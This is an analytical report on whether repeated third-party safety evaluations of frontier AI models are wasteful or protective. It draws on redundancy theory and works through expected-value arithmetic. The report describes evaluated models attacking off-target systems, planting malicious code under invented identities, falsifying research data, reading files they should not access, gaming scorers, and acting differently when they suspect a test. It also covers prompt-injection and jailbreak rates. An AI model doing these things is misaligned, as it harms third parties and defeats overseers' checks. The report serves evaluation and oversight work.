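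| UK AISI | Pre-release; ask which checkpoint | Attacks outside the assigned target | Hacking tasks with a simulated internet | Reasoning visible; ask about safeguards | OpenAI, British government |
| UK AISI | Pre-release; ask which checkpoint | Sabotage of safety research | Simulated AI company | Ask | OpenAI, British government |
| Apollo Research | Near-final | Deception and sabotage | Six simulated environments | Reasoning visible for two of three days | OpenAI |
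| OpenAI | Ask | Prompt injection | Automated attacker | Developer's own | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan | A checkpoint with safeguards | Prompt injection | 1,810 selected attacks | Safeguards on | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Several, including one trained not to refuse | Biological weapons | Laboratory questions and prediction tasks | Developer's own | OpenAI |

CAISI and METR don't have rows yet. CAISI has an agreement with OpenAI, and a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says the US government was among the first to test the model. This is worth following up but isn't enough to add a row. METR's agreement with OpenAI dates from November, after the release, so it isn't evidence that METR tested this model.

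Some outside organisations helped with tests that OpenAI ran itself. For example, SecureBio supplied 322 questions about virology experiments, and Gryphon Scientific helped write another set. An analyst should record these organisations as suppliers under "method", because counting them as testers would exaggerate how much independent checking took place.

None of the nine tests duplicates another, because no two use the same method. In four pairs, both tests cover the same model and the same risk, and their results look inconsistent until one reads the details.

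#### Attacks outside the assigned target

OpenAI and UK AISI both tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby decoy system. With the most reasoning allowed, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

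UK AISI tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to persuade developers to accept it. AISI announced on 28 September that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The new model therefore did better than its predecessor in one test and worse in the other. OpenAI cautions that its test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult tasks. UK AISI reports that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and doesn't yet know how far this affected what the model did. Neither result shows how often Astra would do this in real use.

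#### Sabotage

UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs.

Both findings could be right even if the tests had been identical. If the true rate is 0.17 percent, there is about an 84 percent chance (0.9983¹⁰⁰) of seeing no falsification in 100 independent runs, and still an 18 percent chance in 1,000 runs. An analyst needs to know the number of runs before treating "none found" as a disagreement with "a few found".

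#### Prompt injection

OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections, averaged over single queries. Gray Swan estimated that attackers would succeed at least once in 15 attempts 8.5 percent of the time. If each attempt had a 0.21 percent chance of success, as in OpenAI's result, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1 percent of the time. The different units therefore explain part of the gap between the two results. The choice of attacks and the version tested might explain the rest.

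#### Hacking ability

Astra scored 100 percent when OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another set from 20 recent flaws. Irregular's main test used current products with no planted flaw. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38 percent, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the hardest group. A reader who saw only the perfect score would overestimate what Astra can do against well-defended systems.

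#### Looking for empty cells

Rearranging the same information by risk shows where to look for gaps.

| Risk | OpenAI's own tests | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Yes | Irregular |
| Attacks outside the assigned target | Yes | UK AISI |
| Deception and sabotage | Yes | UK AISI, Apollo |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Gray Swan |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Ask; OpenAI mentions external testing |
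| Contact with unknown agents | Yes | Ask |
| Contact between one user's agents in Codex | Not in the published measurements | Ask |

The last row is the most likely gap. OpenAI measured whether Astra would follow bad instructions on a simulated message board for agents. Astra used the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the bad instructions, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 percent. But OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements cover agents that work for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, and contact each other there, which it had already seen in internal testing. The outside examinations announced later in the year had no entry for groups of agents either, so an analyst should ask METR and UK AISI about this cell first.

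### Why tests of one model give different results

Tests of different versions of a model can look identical in a summary that gives only the model's public name. Developers change a model several times before release, and often afterwards. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten a month later.

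The second test covered a newer checkpoint, so it wasn't a duplicate. The two scores alone are weak evidence of progress, though, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time if the checkpoints were equally capable (Fisher's exact test). The newer checkpoint gave stronger evidence by completing a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

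Safeguards can matter as much as the checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable blocks many requests about biology and hacking, and Mythos allows more of them for approved users. A tester would choose Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable to learn what the public can get out of it. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

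Even the way testers count refusals can change the conclusion. Astra scored 63 percent on the test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent. Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90 percent. Two testers using the same 60 questions and the same checkpoint could therefore disagree about whether Astra had passed the warning level.

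A test of an earlier configuration can also hide a gap in outside testing of the final one. UK AISI examined the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it then fixed a problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The analyst should record the test under the earlier configuration and leave the outside-tester column blank for the final one.

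Testers also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's abilities. They can rewrite the instructions, add software tools, train the model further or let it work for longer. In the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. An institute that stopped at 10 million tokens could therefore have reported weaker performance without making a mistake.

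In UK AISI's test, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because a small change in wording can make such a large difference, the method column should include the instructions, or at least a note on what they forbid.

Developers also change their tests. On 22 September OpenAI announced that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. Astra now has two results for some tests, which an analyst could mistake for two separate tests of the same thing. Recording both the test's name and the date of the system card would prevent this.

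A table of scores can make a second analysis look redundant when testers get similar results but explain them differently. UK AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models had improved through training or had noticed they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

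### Claude Mythos 5.1, a gap beside heavy testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a system card of more than 200 pages. Anthropic had evaluated the model in seven areas, mostly in-house. METR tested whether the model could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this risk was low. Another outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to access.

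UK AISI reportedly didn't receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mondaq states this as fact, but the articles by ITPro, TNW (*Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*) and Ticong (2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*) all draw on one Financial Times report, so they count as a single source. TNW says it had not independently verified the story.

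The closest thing to a first-hand account is a Cabinet Office statement to ITPro. A spokesperson said UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra before its release, but didn't say whether the institute had done the same for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hadn't replied to ITPro by publication. An inventory should therefore list Mythos 5.1 as "reportedly not submitted" until Anthropic or the institute settles the question.

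Version names cause trouble here as well. ITPro writes that UK AISI had access to Mythos 5 when it launched in April. The institute's own page, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, identifies the April model as Mythos Preview. With the versions separated, the public record looks like this:

| Tester | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested in April and May | Tested in July | Reportedly no access before release |
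| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Ask | Began testing in September | No access as of September |
| METR | Ask | Ask | Tested before release |
| US organisations comparable to UK AISI | Ask | Ask | Reportedly had access |

The British government therefore seems to have had no results of its own on Mythos 5.1, which several other organisations had examined. The July test of Mythos 5 is a poor substitute. It was part of a hacking challenge that UK AISI ran 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, and most of the ten involved Mythos 5. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute used configurations that weren't commercially available. Mythos 5.1 might behave better or worse than Mythos 5 did in the test.

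UK AISI could test Fable 5.1 after release, since it has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and is open to the public. Those tests would show what Fable 5.1's safeguards let through, but not what Mythos 5.1 could do for an approved user or someone who stole the weights.

Anthropic may simply have limited access to Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States. *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, says that Anthropic was offering the model only to vetted organisations, all of them American for the time being. British officials feared that American companies more widely would turn protectionist, according to the Financial Times. But OpenAI had just given UK AISI access to Astra, which is evidence against a general withdrawal, at least in September.

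Testing by American bodies may not fully replace UK AISI's. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, replacing UK AISI with CAISI would mean less testing, even though the grid would still have an entry for a government institute.

### What a test costs

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year of work, describes how long its tests take. The institute was piloting three tiers of testing, with worrying results in one tier leading to tests in the next.

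| Tier | Work involved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual elicitation, new attack strategies and some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full testing by experts, sometimes with studies of how much a model helps people | Several weeks |

The institute described the tiers as an ideal that it was working towards, and models have changed a lot since, so the tiers are only rough guides for 2026. They still suggest that finding repeated elevated tests would save more time than finding repeated light ones, since dropping an elevated test could free a team of specialists for weeks, compared with a few days for a light test.

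Designing a test takes expert time too. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to measure how well people do on one of its biology tests, and 12 for another. SecureBio used 36 virologists for a third. A second organisation that built similar tests from scratch would have to recruit comparable people, even if running the tests took only an afternoon.

Computing costs depend on how long a model works and how many runs the tester needs. If UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens applied to each of the ten attempts at the 32-step attack, the attempts could have used a billion tokens in total. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, that would be $10,000 for one model on one simulation. Looking for rare behaviour takes many more runs, though usually shorter ones. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious misbehaviour in 34 of them with Astra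 and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample of 1,000 tasks would probably have contained one Astra case or none.

UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This could reduce the computing power used without reducing the number of testers.

Time with a model before release may be harder to get than computing power. Apollo had Astra for three days, with visible reasoning and fast access for only two. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because the testing period was so short and partly because Astra so often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. If Apollo had used those days to repeat another tester's automated checks, it would have had no time for its own.

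## Deciding whether repetition is waste or protection

If Apollo had spent its three days with Astra repeating another tester's checks, whether it wasted that time would depend on how often the other tester misses a danger and whether Apollo would have missed it too. Engineers and political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for aircraft, nuclear plants and government agencies.

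### Landau's defence of duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an emergency landing he experienced. The rudder was faulty, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is very redundant, meaning that if one part fails, others can do its work. Government reformers, by contrast, wanted to remove every overlap between agencies, which leaves no backup when one makes a mistake.

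The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes in the 1950s. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) shows why engineers like this approach. If a part and its backup each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in some period, the chance that both fail is 0.0001², or 1 in 100 million. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (Acquisition Talk, 2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes Landau's argument that costs can stay manageable because reliability rises geometrically while the number of backups rises arithmetically.

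Redundancy also reveals mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's argument that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" couldn't detect error. He wanted agencies to try competing strategies separately and at the same time, because every new plan is an experiment and needs something to compare it with. In the blog's example, the Pentagon was paying an average of over $400 million per rocket launch, and nobody could have known that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. Similarly, a developer with only one hacking test can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

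Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems* develops the argument, treating overlapping agencies as a practical response to uncertainty. Besides Landau's point about reliability, Bendor considers the economist William Niskanen's idea that agencies with the same job compete and become more efficient. But competition between AI testers could do harm if developers choose their own testers and prefer those who are easy to satisfy.

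### Why backups fail together

Multiplying the parts' failure probabilities gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. Brooker (2023), in a blog post on computer systems, points out that a group of poor machines quickly becomes more dependable than one good machine if failures are independent, but loses that advantage if the machines tend to fail at the same time. A common-cause failure occurs when several checks fail together because they share a method, supplier or assumption.

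Downer describes several aerospace cases in which one cause affected every redundant part. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too big for it to handle. The backup was identical, so it shut down too a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff left seals out of the oil lines on all three engines. Airlines that fly twin-engine planes across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

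Using people as backups can create new problems. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Other researchers summarise his reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. An example of common-mode error, also called common-cause failure, is that any new guard might be working for the attackers and could betray the whole force. Shirking happens when each guard does less because they expect the others to make up for it. Overcompensation means taking more risks because a backup exists. Downer sees an example in the Challenger disaster, where NASA knew that the space shuttle's O-ring seals were troublesome but relied on the second seal behind each one.

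A developer could shorten its own tests because UK AISI will also examine the model, while UK AISI skips a check that it assumes the developer has done. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work for treating each agency's behaviour as fixed, when agencies can choose how much effort to make. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper that builds on Sagan's, shows that free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable, even when cost is not a constraint. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for Sagan's warnings about common-mode error and shirking, but not for his warning about overcompensation.

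These results depend heavily on the models' assumptions. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force's effectiveness peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was closer to the truth. He also argued that a larger force can make each guard more useful, for instance by allowing two people on every critical task.

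Sagan's warning is therefore a reason to check for these effects, but it doesn't show that a second AI tester would do harm. Bunn's concern about rushed hiring may be more pressing. He cited evidence that some nuclear plants had lowered their hiring standards and shortened training when they had to find guards quickly. The same could happen with AI auditors, because the companies that signed the White House accord gave themselves less than a month to hire them.

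### The chance that every tester misses a danger

GAO's questions about effects help an analyst list what a second test might add. Some arithmetic is necessary to estimate how much it adds.

Suppose that each tester misses a danger with probability *p*, and that a share β of those misses has a common cause that would make every tester miss it. The common cause then occurs with probability β*p*. Each tester also misses the danger for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)*p*. For all *n* testers to miss it, either the common cause must occur or every tester must miss it separately:

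chance that all miss ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The result is approximate because the common cause and the separate misses can coincide. With a *p* of 0.2 and a β of 0.5, the error is only about a tenth of a percentage point:

| Testers | Common cause | Separate misses | All miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01% | 10.01% |

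Adding more similar testers cannot bring the chance that they all miss a danger below 10 percent. If their misses had no common cause, two testers would both miss 4 percent of dangers, and three would all miss 0.8 percent.

Common causes of failure matter even more when each check is very reliable. In Downer's example, two parts each fail 1 time in 10,000, so the chance of both failing together is 1 in 100 million if their failures are independent. If 10 percent of each part's failures come from a common cause (a β of 10 percent), that chance rises to about 1 in 100,000.

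### What another test is worth

To decide whether another test is worthwhile, the analyst also needs the probability that the danger exists, the loss it would cause and the cost of each test. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 5 percent, $1 billion and $1 million, and that the developer prevents the whole loss if any tester finds the danger. The expected loss without testing is then $50 million, so each test is worth $50 million multiplied by the amount it reduces the chance that every tester misses the danger.

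The first test reduces that chance by 80 percentage points and is worth $40 million. A second reduces it by another 9 points, from 20 percent to 11, and is worth about $4.5 million. A third reduces it by only 0.9 of a point and is worth about $0.45 million, which is less than it costs.

A third tester unaffected by the common cause would be a much better buy. It would miss only a fifth of the dangers the other two missed, which would cut the overall chance of missing a danger from 11 percent to 2.2 percent. That reduction is worth about $4.4 million.

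The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Value of second test | Value of third, similar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 million | $0.45 million |
| Danger is 1% likely | $0.9 million | $0.09 million |
| Danger is 20% likely | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| Loss is $100 million | $0.45 million | $0.045 million |
| Loss is $10 billion | $45 million | $4.5 million |
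| Each tester misses 10% of dangers | $2.4 million | $0.12 million |
| Each tester misses 40% of dangers | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| No misses have a common cause | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| 90% of misses have a common cause | $0.98 million | $0.02 million |

At $1 million per test, the second test is worth buying if the danger is more than about 1.1 percent likely, the loss is more than about $220 million, or β is below about 90 percent. The third is worth buying only if the danger is more than 11 percent likely, the loss is more than about $2.2 billion, or β is below about 23 percent. At $100,000 per test, even the third would be worth buying.

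Nobody knows the chance or the cost of a new AI danger precisely enough to take these dollar figures literally. If the true chance is 1 percent and the analyst enters 5, every value comes out five times too high. But with these miss rates, a third tester free of the common cause is worth almost ten times as much as one similar to the first two, however likely or costly the danger is, because both values change in the same proportion. An analyst can therefore tell which kind of tester to look for even without a defensible estimate of the loss.

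The values also hold only if somebody acts on what the testers find. If the developer ignores half the warnings, each test is worth half as much.

Shirking would raise *p*, each tester's miss rate. Suppose β stays at 50 percent, but each tester relaxes on learning of the other, and its miss rate rises from 20 percent to 34 percent. The pair would then miss about 20 percent of dangers, the same share one careful tester would miss alone.

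### False alarms and accidents

A tester can also report a danger that doesn't exist. If two testers each do this independently in 5 percent of the cases where there is no danger, at least one of them raises a false alarm in 9.75 percent of those cases (1 − 0.95²), which is 4.75 percentage points more than with one tester. In the example, the danger is absent 95 percent of the time, so if a false alarm delayed a release at a cost of $10 million, the second test would be worth about $0.45 million less. At $100 million per false alarm, the cost would cancel the whole $4.5 million benefit.

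A developer that acted only when both testers agreed would reduce false alarms to 0.25 percent, but would fail to act on about 29 percent of real dangers, compared with 20 percent if it relied on one tester.

Von Neumann's majority rule is a compromise. If the developer acts when at least two of three similar testers raise an alarm, it overlooks about 12.8 percent of dangers and responds to false alarms 0.7 percent of the time. It needs the third tester only when the first two disagree, in about one case in ten, so a third test can be worth buying to settle disagreements even if it isn't worth buying every time. With the example's numbers, the majority rule is better than acting on every alarm once a false alarm costs more than about $12 million. The third tester has to reach its own conclusion before seeing the other two testers' results.

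Repeating a test can add risk if the test itself is dangerous. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of losing the plane is 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing all power. Similarly, each repeat of a hacking test gives the model another chance to reach a real network. A 1 percent chance of an accident costing $100 million would add $1 million to the test's expected cost.

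### How independent are AI testers?

Second testers have sometimes found what developers missed. UK AISI saw Astra attack systems outside its assigned target, behavior that OpenAI's decoy test had not elicited. OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-5.5 after UK AISI examined its safeguards, and METR found weaknesses in the evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report. The Astra case is the strongest example because both tests concerned the same model and risk, and the difference in method seems to have mattered.

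These cases show that β is below 1 for some dangers, but not how far below. A second test that finds nothing is less likely to make the news, and nobody can report a danger that every tester missed.

There are also good reasons to think β is well above zero. Apollo and UK AISI both reported signs that Astra suspected it was in a test or simulation. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass any number of them. For that danger, β could be close to 1, and another set of simulated tasks would add little. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would probably add more. Downer calls this kind of variety functional diversity, because the two checks use different inputs. His example is US Navy navigators, who compare a satellite position with bearings from landmarks.

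Testers can also share materials. An outside tester that reused the SecureBio questions from OpenAI's biology tests would have different staff and a different employer, but would still miss any ability the questions didn't cover.

Separate teams may make the same choices even without sharing anything. Downer notes that designers from similar professional cultures tend to arrive at similar designs when given the same problem in the same terms. He cites experiments in which differently designed backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would have been. That research was about engineered systems and doesn't measure the effect for AI testers, but it suggests that hiring a second organisation gives only part of the benefit of full independence.

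#### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, Meta and Google each reported that a model had reached outside computer systems during testing that involved Irregular. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported similar incidents. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that the incidents at all four companies were part of the same issue.

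The four companies announced the incidents over seven weeks, which made them look like separate failures. An analyst who counted them separately would conclude that four developers had each lost control of a model, when much of the problem lay in one supplier's test environment. What each model did still matters, so the analyst should record four outcomes and one common cause.

The formula above describes several testers of one model, whereas here one tester served several developers. Independence still matters, because a developer might check Irregular's result against a rival developer's. If both results came from the same faulty environment, their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right. A tester with its own environment wouldn't have had this particular fault, although UK AISI's hacking tests in July also led to unauthorised action on the live internet.

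The fault also went unreported for some time. Google's incidents happened in May. The Brussels Times article *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that the company detected them in July, and Constantin writes that Irregular told the developers late that month. Meta said it learned of its incident from Irregular. Griffin and Metz report that Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner over internet access. Each side may have relied on the other to check the connection, which is the kind of failure Sagan warned about, but the public accounts don't show whether this happened.

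#### Measuring the common share

Testers could estimate β by experiment. Guards at American nuclear sites face mock attackers with harmless weapons, and Bunn suggested using those exercises to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. AI developers could similarly plant known flaws in test copies of a model and ask two testers to find them without consulting each other.

Suppose each tester misses 20 of 100 planted flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss about four of the same flaws. If they both miss 11, β is about 0.5. With only 100 flaws, chance could easily move that count from 11 to 7 or 16, so a good estimate would need several hundred. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, and a model trained to have a flaw may not hide it as a misaligned model would. The experiment would still give a measured estimate instead of a guess, and the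 testers could use the list of flaws they both missed to decide what to work on.

### A short test for keeping a second check

Until someone has measured β for the testers in question, an analyst can put four questions to a repeated test:

1. Does it use a different method? New tasks, tools or sources of evidence count, but a new logo on the same questions doesn't.
2. Does the tester have different interests? A tester that depends on the developer for fees or future access may hesitate to report bad news.
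3. Would it fail for different reasons? The analyst should list what could make the first tester miss the danger, such as a shared contractor or a model that recognises tests, and check whether the second tester has the same weakness.
4. Would someone act if the two results disagreed? That person has to see both results and be able to order a fix, a further test or a delay.

UK AISI's test of whether Astra would attack outside systems is a fairly good check on OpenAI's test. The methods differ, and the institute doesn't sell the model, though it depends on OpenAI for access. Astra could have recognised either test as artificial, so the two may share a weakness. If the results disagreed, OpenAI could act on that, but UK AISI has no power to make it do so. On balance, the second test is worth keeping, and any money for a third should go to a study of how Astra behaves in real use.

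The hypothetical British and American institutes that ran the same hacking problems with the same tools would get less protection from the repetition. They answer to different governments, but a problem set that was too easy or badly scored would mislead both. One institute could rerun a small sample to catch mistakes in the other's work and spend the rest of its time with the model on something else.

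## Sharing evaluations and their results

Reliance means using another body's result instead of repeating the work. For example, an institute that reruns only a sample of another's test relies on the other's result for everything outside the sample. Reliance saves work but carries over any mistake in the original. Both the saving and the risk depend on what one body shares with the other.

### Four things to share

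| What one body shares | What it saves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test design: tasks, questions and scoring rules | Recruiting experts and writing tasks | The questions leak into training data, or both bodies overlook the same danger |
| Software that runs the tasks and records the answers | Engineering time | A bug or an unsafe internet connection affects every user |
| Results: scores, transcripts and conclusions | The whole test | The result answers a slightly different question from the one the second body has |
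| Access to the model | Waiting for the public release | The tester learns trade secrets, or a thief reaches the model through the tester |

An organization that reuses another's test design or software still has to run the test, but it gets fresh evidence about the version of the model it cares about. Reusing the other organization's results saves much more work but requires much more trust in that organization. Sharing access to a model, by contrast, usually leads to more testing.

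Organisations can share any of the four without the others. For example, UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so two institutes can use the same program to run completely different tasks.

### What a second body needs before it relies on a result

Before it skips its own test, the second body should have seven things from the first:

- the exact model version, including the checkpoint and settings such as whether the model reasons before it answers
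- which safeguards were on, including any filters outside the model
- how hard the tester tried to bring out the behaviour, in instructions, attempts and computing
- the tools the model could use
- the raw records, meaning the transcripts and the score each one received
- the uncertainty, including the number of runs
- conflicts of interest, such as who paid, who chose the tests and who could edit the report

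The second body can use the version, safeguards, effort and tools to judge whether the result answers its question, and the records, uncertainty and conflicts to judge how far to believe it.

A public tracker that the testing company Gray Swan introduced in December 2026 shows why evaluation scores need to come with details of how the tests were run and scored. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring system 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. One failure in 25 would be 4 percent, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly or scored them in fractions. A body would need to know which method Gray Swan used before relying on the 0.8 percent figure.

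Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and has final say over their conclusions. It also tested Astra for OpenAI and has written 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, another company whose models it ranks. Nvidia's models did badly in the published results, which is some reassurance, but a second body should still know about both relationships.

#### One missing setting

Suppose a health ministry plans to let a chatbot answer patients' questions, with the model's reasoning turned on. The ministry will accept the model if no more than 5 percent of jailbreaks succeed. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. A safety institute abroad has already tried 1,000 jailbreaks on the same checkpoint, and 20 of them (2 percent) worked, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. Because this is well below its limit, the ministry skips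 its own test.

The institute had turned reasoning off to save money and didn't disclose this in its report. With reasoning on, 80 of the same 1,000 attempts would have succeeded. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a month, the ministry will expect about 200 successes but see about 800. The confidence interval doesn't account for this difference because it covers only chance variation under the setting the institute used.

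The omission could matter, though the ministry might have thought it harmless because reasoning often makes models safer. When OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude models, they did better with reasoning off in one jailbreak scenario. In another, they matched OpenAI's o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A second body with the transcripts could have found those mistakes too.

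The ministry could have protected itself by rerunning 200 of the attempts with its own settings, at a fifth of the cost of a full test. It would have seen about 16 successes instead of the roughly four it expected.

### Sorting information into three classes

Institutes can't share everything that would help others rely on their results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a procedure for the British and American institutes, which hold more information than most because the leading developers are in or close to their jurisdictions. For each item, they would ask whether it could contain a company's sensitive proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security.

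If both answers are no, the institutes share the item with the international network by default. If either answer is yes, they keep it from the network, though they may give it to a trusted ally. Otherwise they decide case by case.

| Class | Thurnherr's label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | "No Brainers" | Standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
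| Disputed | "Gray Area" | Early research findings, detailed test methods, forecasts of risks and capabilities, results on models that are already public |
| High trust | "High Trust" | Results on unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

Before a model's release, an institute's findings belong in the high-trust class because a leak could help the developer's competitors. Thurnherr moves the same findings to the disputed class once the model is public.

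The scheme therefore withholds the information that would do most to prevent repeated tests before a release. But it classes research agendas and an institute's other plans as easy to share. Two institutes could agree that one will test for autonomous hacking and the other for help with biological weapons, without naming a model or giving a score. That would prevent some duplication, although neither could rely on the other's findings until later.

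Thurnherr calls these classifications preliminary and expects them to need frequent revision. Much of the case for secrecy is that institutes need developers' goodwill to get access, but this matters less for a body such as the EU AI Office, which can demand access. The scheme also depends on institutes wanting to share. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, so other institutes can't count on receiving even the information classified as easy to share.

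### Who should write the tests

A shared test has to come from somewhere, and its author affects how far others can trust it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four arrangements:

- A government institute writes the test itself. It can use classified information and stay independent of developers, but the work is expensive and does little to support outside evaluators.
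- The institute writes the test with experts it hires. They bring specialised knowledge, and the institute can still supervise them closely, but coordinating the work takes time and money.
- An institute or AI company pays an outside group to write the test alone. Several groups can try different methods and repeat each other's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
- A developer writes the test. This is often cheap and draws on a great deal of expertise, but the company benefits if its own models look safe.

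Thurnherr and colleagues recommend asking first who can write a particular test and then which of them should. Their criteria include expertise, security clearance, urgency, cost, access to models and the test writer's incentives. Most private groups could not write a test that uses classified data on engineered pathogens, for example. But the paper warns against exaggerating the need for clearance, because many biology tests measure only how well a model helps someone plan or troubleshoot laboratory work. Many groups could write those tests, so incentives and cost would matter more.

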